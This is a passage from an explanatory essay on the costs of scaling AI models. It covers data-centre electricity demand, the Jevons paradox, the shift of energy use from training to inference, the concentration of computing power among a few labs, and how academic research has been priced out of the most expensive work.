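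Total electricity consumption has nevertheless grown quickly. Patterson's group had been reassured by the years from 2010 to 2018, when data centres' computing capacity grew by 550 percent and their energy use by only 6 percent. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that in that year alone, electricity use rose by 17 percent across all data centres and by 50 percent in those built mainly for AI. The IEA expects the total for all data centres to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030.

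World electricity consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7 percent of it. AI's share is smaller, because data centres also run ordinary websites and business software.

The largest AI data centres show how much the scale has changed. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, had 946 megawatts of IT power. At full power, it would use as much energy as GPT-3's training in

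1,287 megawatt-hours ÷ 946 megawatts ≈ 1.4 hours

It would use as much energy in about 35 hours as training GPT-4 did. Over a year it would use 8.3 terawatt-hours, more than half of what Google used in 2020.

Efficiency gains did not lower total energy use, because people use AI more and ask it to do harder things. In Kauf's charts, a simple text answer uses a few tenths of a watt-hour, while an agent, which works through many steps with software tools, uses tens of watt-hours on a task. Suppose a simple answer takes 0.3 watt-hours and an agent's task takes 30. If a user gives one request in ten to an agent, the average rises to 3.3 watt-hours, which cancels a tenfold improvement in efficiency even if nobody makes more requests. The IEA also reports that the major providers' active users tripled in a year.

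Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, see this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes a technology cheaper and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. They cite AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed how a few graphics processors could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Researchers then used far more graphics processors.

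Efficiency must explain some of the growth, since few people could afford to run agents at 2020 prices. It is hard to say how much, because nobody can observe how far AI use would have spread without the efficiency gains. Higher energy use also isn't necessarily waste, since an agent that finishes a day's programming does far more for its user than a chatbot that answers one question.

The IEA also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. This is a serious reply to the critics, but the savings depend on companies overcoming obstacles such as a lack of skills and data. Much of the savings may also come from specialised programs rather than large language models. And if AI speeds up economic growth,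 the agency expects energy demand to rise by 1 to 4 percent as a result.

Clean electricity has helped less than Patterson's group hoped. Technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. But connecting to the grid takes years, so many American developers plan to burn natural gas on site. Google and Microsoft said in 2024 that they would miss their climate targets because of AI's energy demands, as Varoquaux and colleagues note. The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2 percent of the electricity sector's total. The ethics group's question of fairness remains even if that share is small, because a warmer climate also harms people who never use the models.

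### Does the energy go to training or to use?

The ethics group wrote mostly about training, although it noted that running a model can cost more. About 110 billion simple answers at 0.3 watt-hours each, or about a billion agent tasks, would use as much electricity as training GPT-4.

No complete figures exist for the industry. Patterson's 2021 paper and Varoquaux and colleagues collected estimates from four companies, which measured different things:

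| Company | Share due to use | Measured as |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | about one third | carbon footprint of AI |
| Google | 60% | energy for machine learning |
| Nvidia | 80–90% | machine learning workload |
| Amazon | 90% | demand for machine learning in the cloud |

All four predate the boom in AI agents. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the agency as saying that the balance has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", which means using the trained models.

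Companies train many experimental models for each one they release. Morand and colleagues left these out, but cite evidence that such models can account for at least half of a model's development footprint. Reinforcement learning also makes the division between training and use less clear, because a model has to write millions of answers during training.

A larger model takes more energy for each token, but with the shift towards use, the total also depends on how many people use the model and how long its answers are. Total energy use rose after GPT-4 even though leading models became cheaper to serve. The ethics group was right that the total would rise, but larger models were only one of the causes.

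### Has size concentrated the field?

Spending is now far beyond what either side discussed in 2020. Jones had imagined a model costing a billion dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about 10,000 times the estimated computing cost of training GPT-3. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres. The IEA expected their investment to rise another 75 percent in 2026, and by then it exceeded global investment in oil and gas production.

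Varoquaux and colleagues argue that such costs concentrate power. Few outsiders can buy enough processors, so even well-funded start-ups rent them from large cloud companies that may also be their investors and competitors. Three cloud companies provided two thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, and much of that money goes back to cloud companies as rent.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent. The computing power these five labs didn't use ran other companies' language models, open models, and systems such as those that choose what people see on social media.

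The leading companies' share of AI computing is growing, though. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent of the world's AI computing and kept expanding a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80 percent within five years. It offers this as an illustration, since chip production might not keep up.

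Newcomers can still join the leaders, as Anthropic did after its founding in 2021, but they need billions of dollars. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its older Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. A company can evidently build one of the world's best models on rented computers, but it then depends on a competitor to supply them.

Defenders of scale can answer that prices fall. A model of GPT-3's quality soon cost far less, and anyone can now download much better ones, which has given many more people access to any given level of ability. The best models are still expensive to build, because the leading developers spend their savings on further improvements. Renting a graphics processor also became about 30 percent more expensive in 2026 as demand exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI.

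### Has it crowded out other research?

Varoquaux and colleagues object that AI researchers focus too much on scale and too little on everything else, though they do not deny that scale is useful. Reviewers ask for large experiments, which many university labs can run only with a company's help. Academic teams have therefore become less common in research that needs a lot of computing.

They give examples of problems where large models bring little or no benefit. On tables of business data, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and train much faster. In a study of patients with epilepsy, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted seizures as well as deep learning. One robot used an image-recognition network of only 11 million parameters to learn household jobs such as serving dishes.

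These examples make a good case against using a large model for everything, but they are weaker evidence that large models have crowded out other methods. Linear and tree-based models are still the most widely used, according to industry surveys cited in the same paper. The examples also do not show that small systems could have matched large ones at writing software or proving theorems.

There is stronger evidence that many academics cannot take part in the most expensive research. Even Google's Patterson and colleagues acknowledged in a 2021 paper that the cost of training put this style of research out of reach for many, and called that a reason to make models more efficient.

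Strubell and colleagues suggested in 2019 that governments pay for a computing centre shared by universities. They calculated that the hardware for their grammar project would cost $145,000, about half the price of renting it, and other projects could use it afterwards. Such a centre would let academics test new methods on small models, but it would now need a budget in the billions to train a competitor to the leading models.
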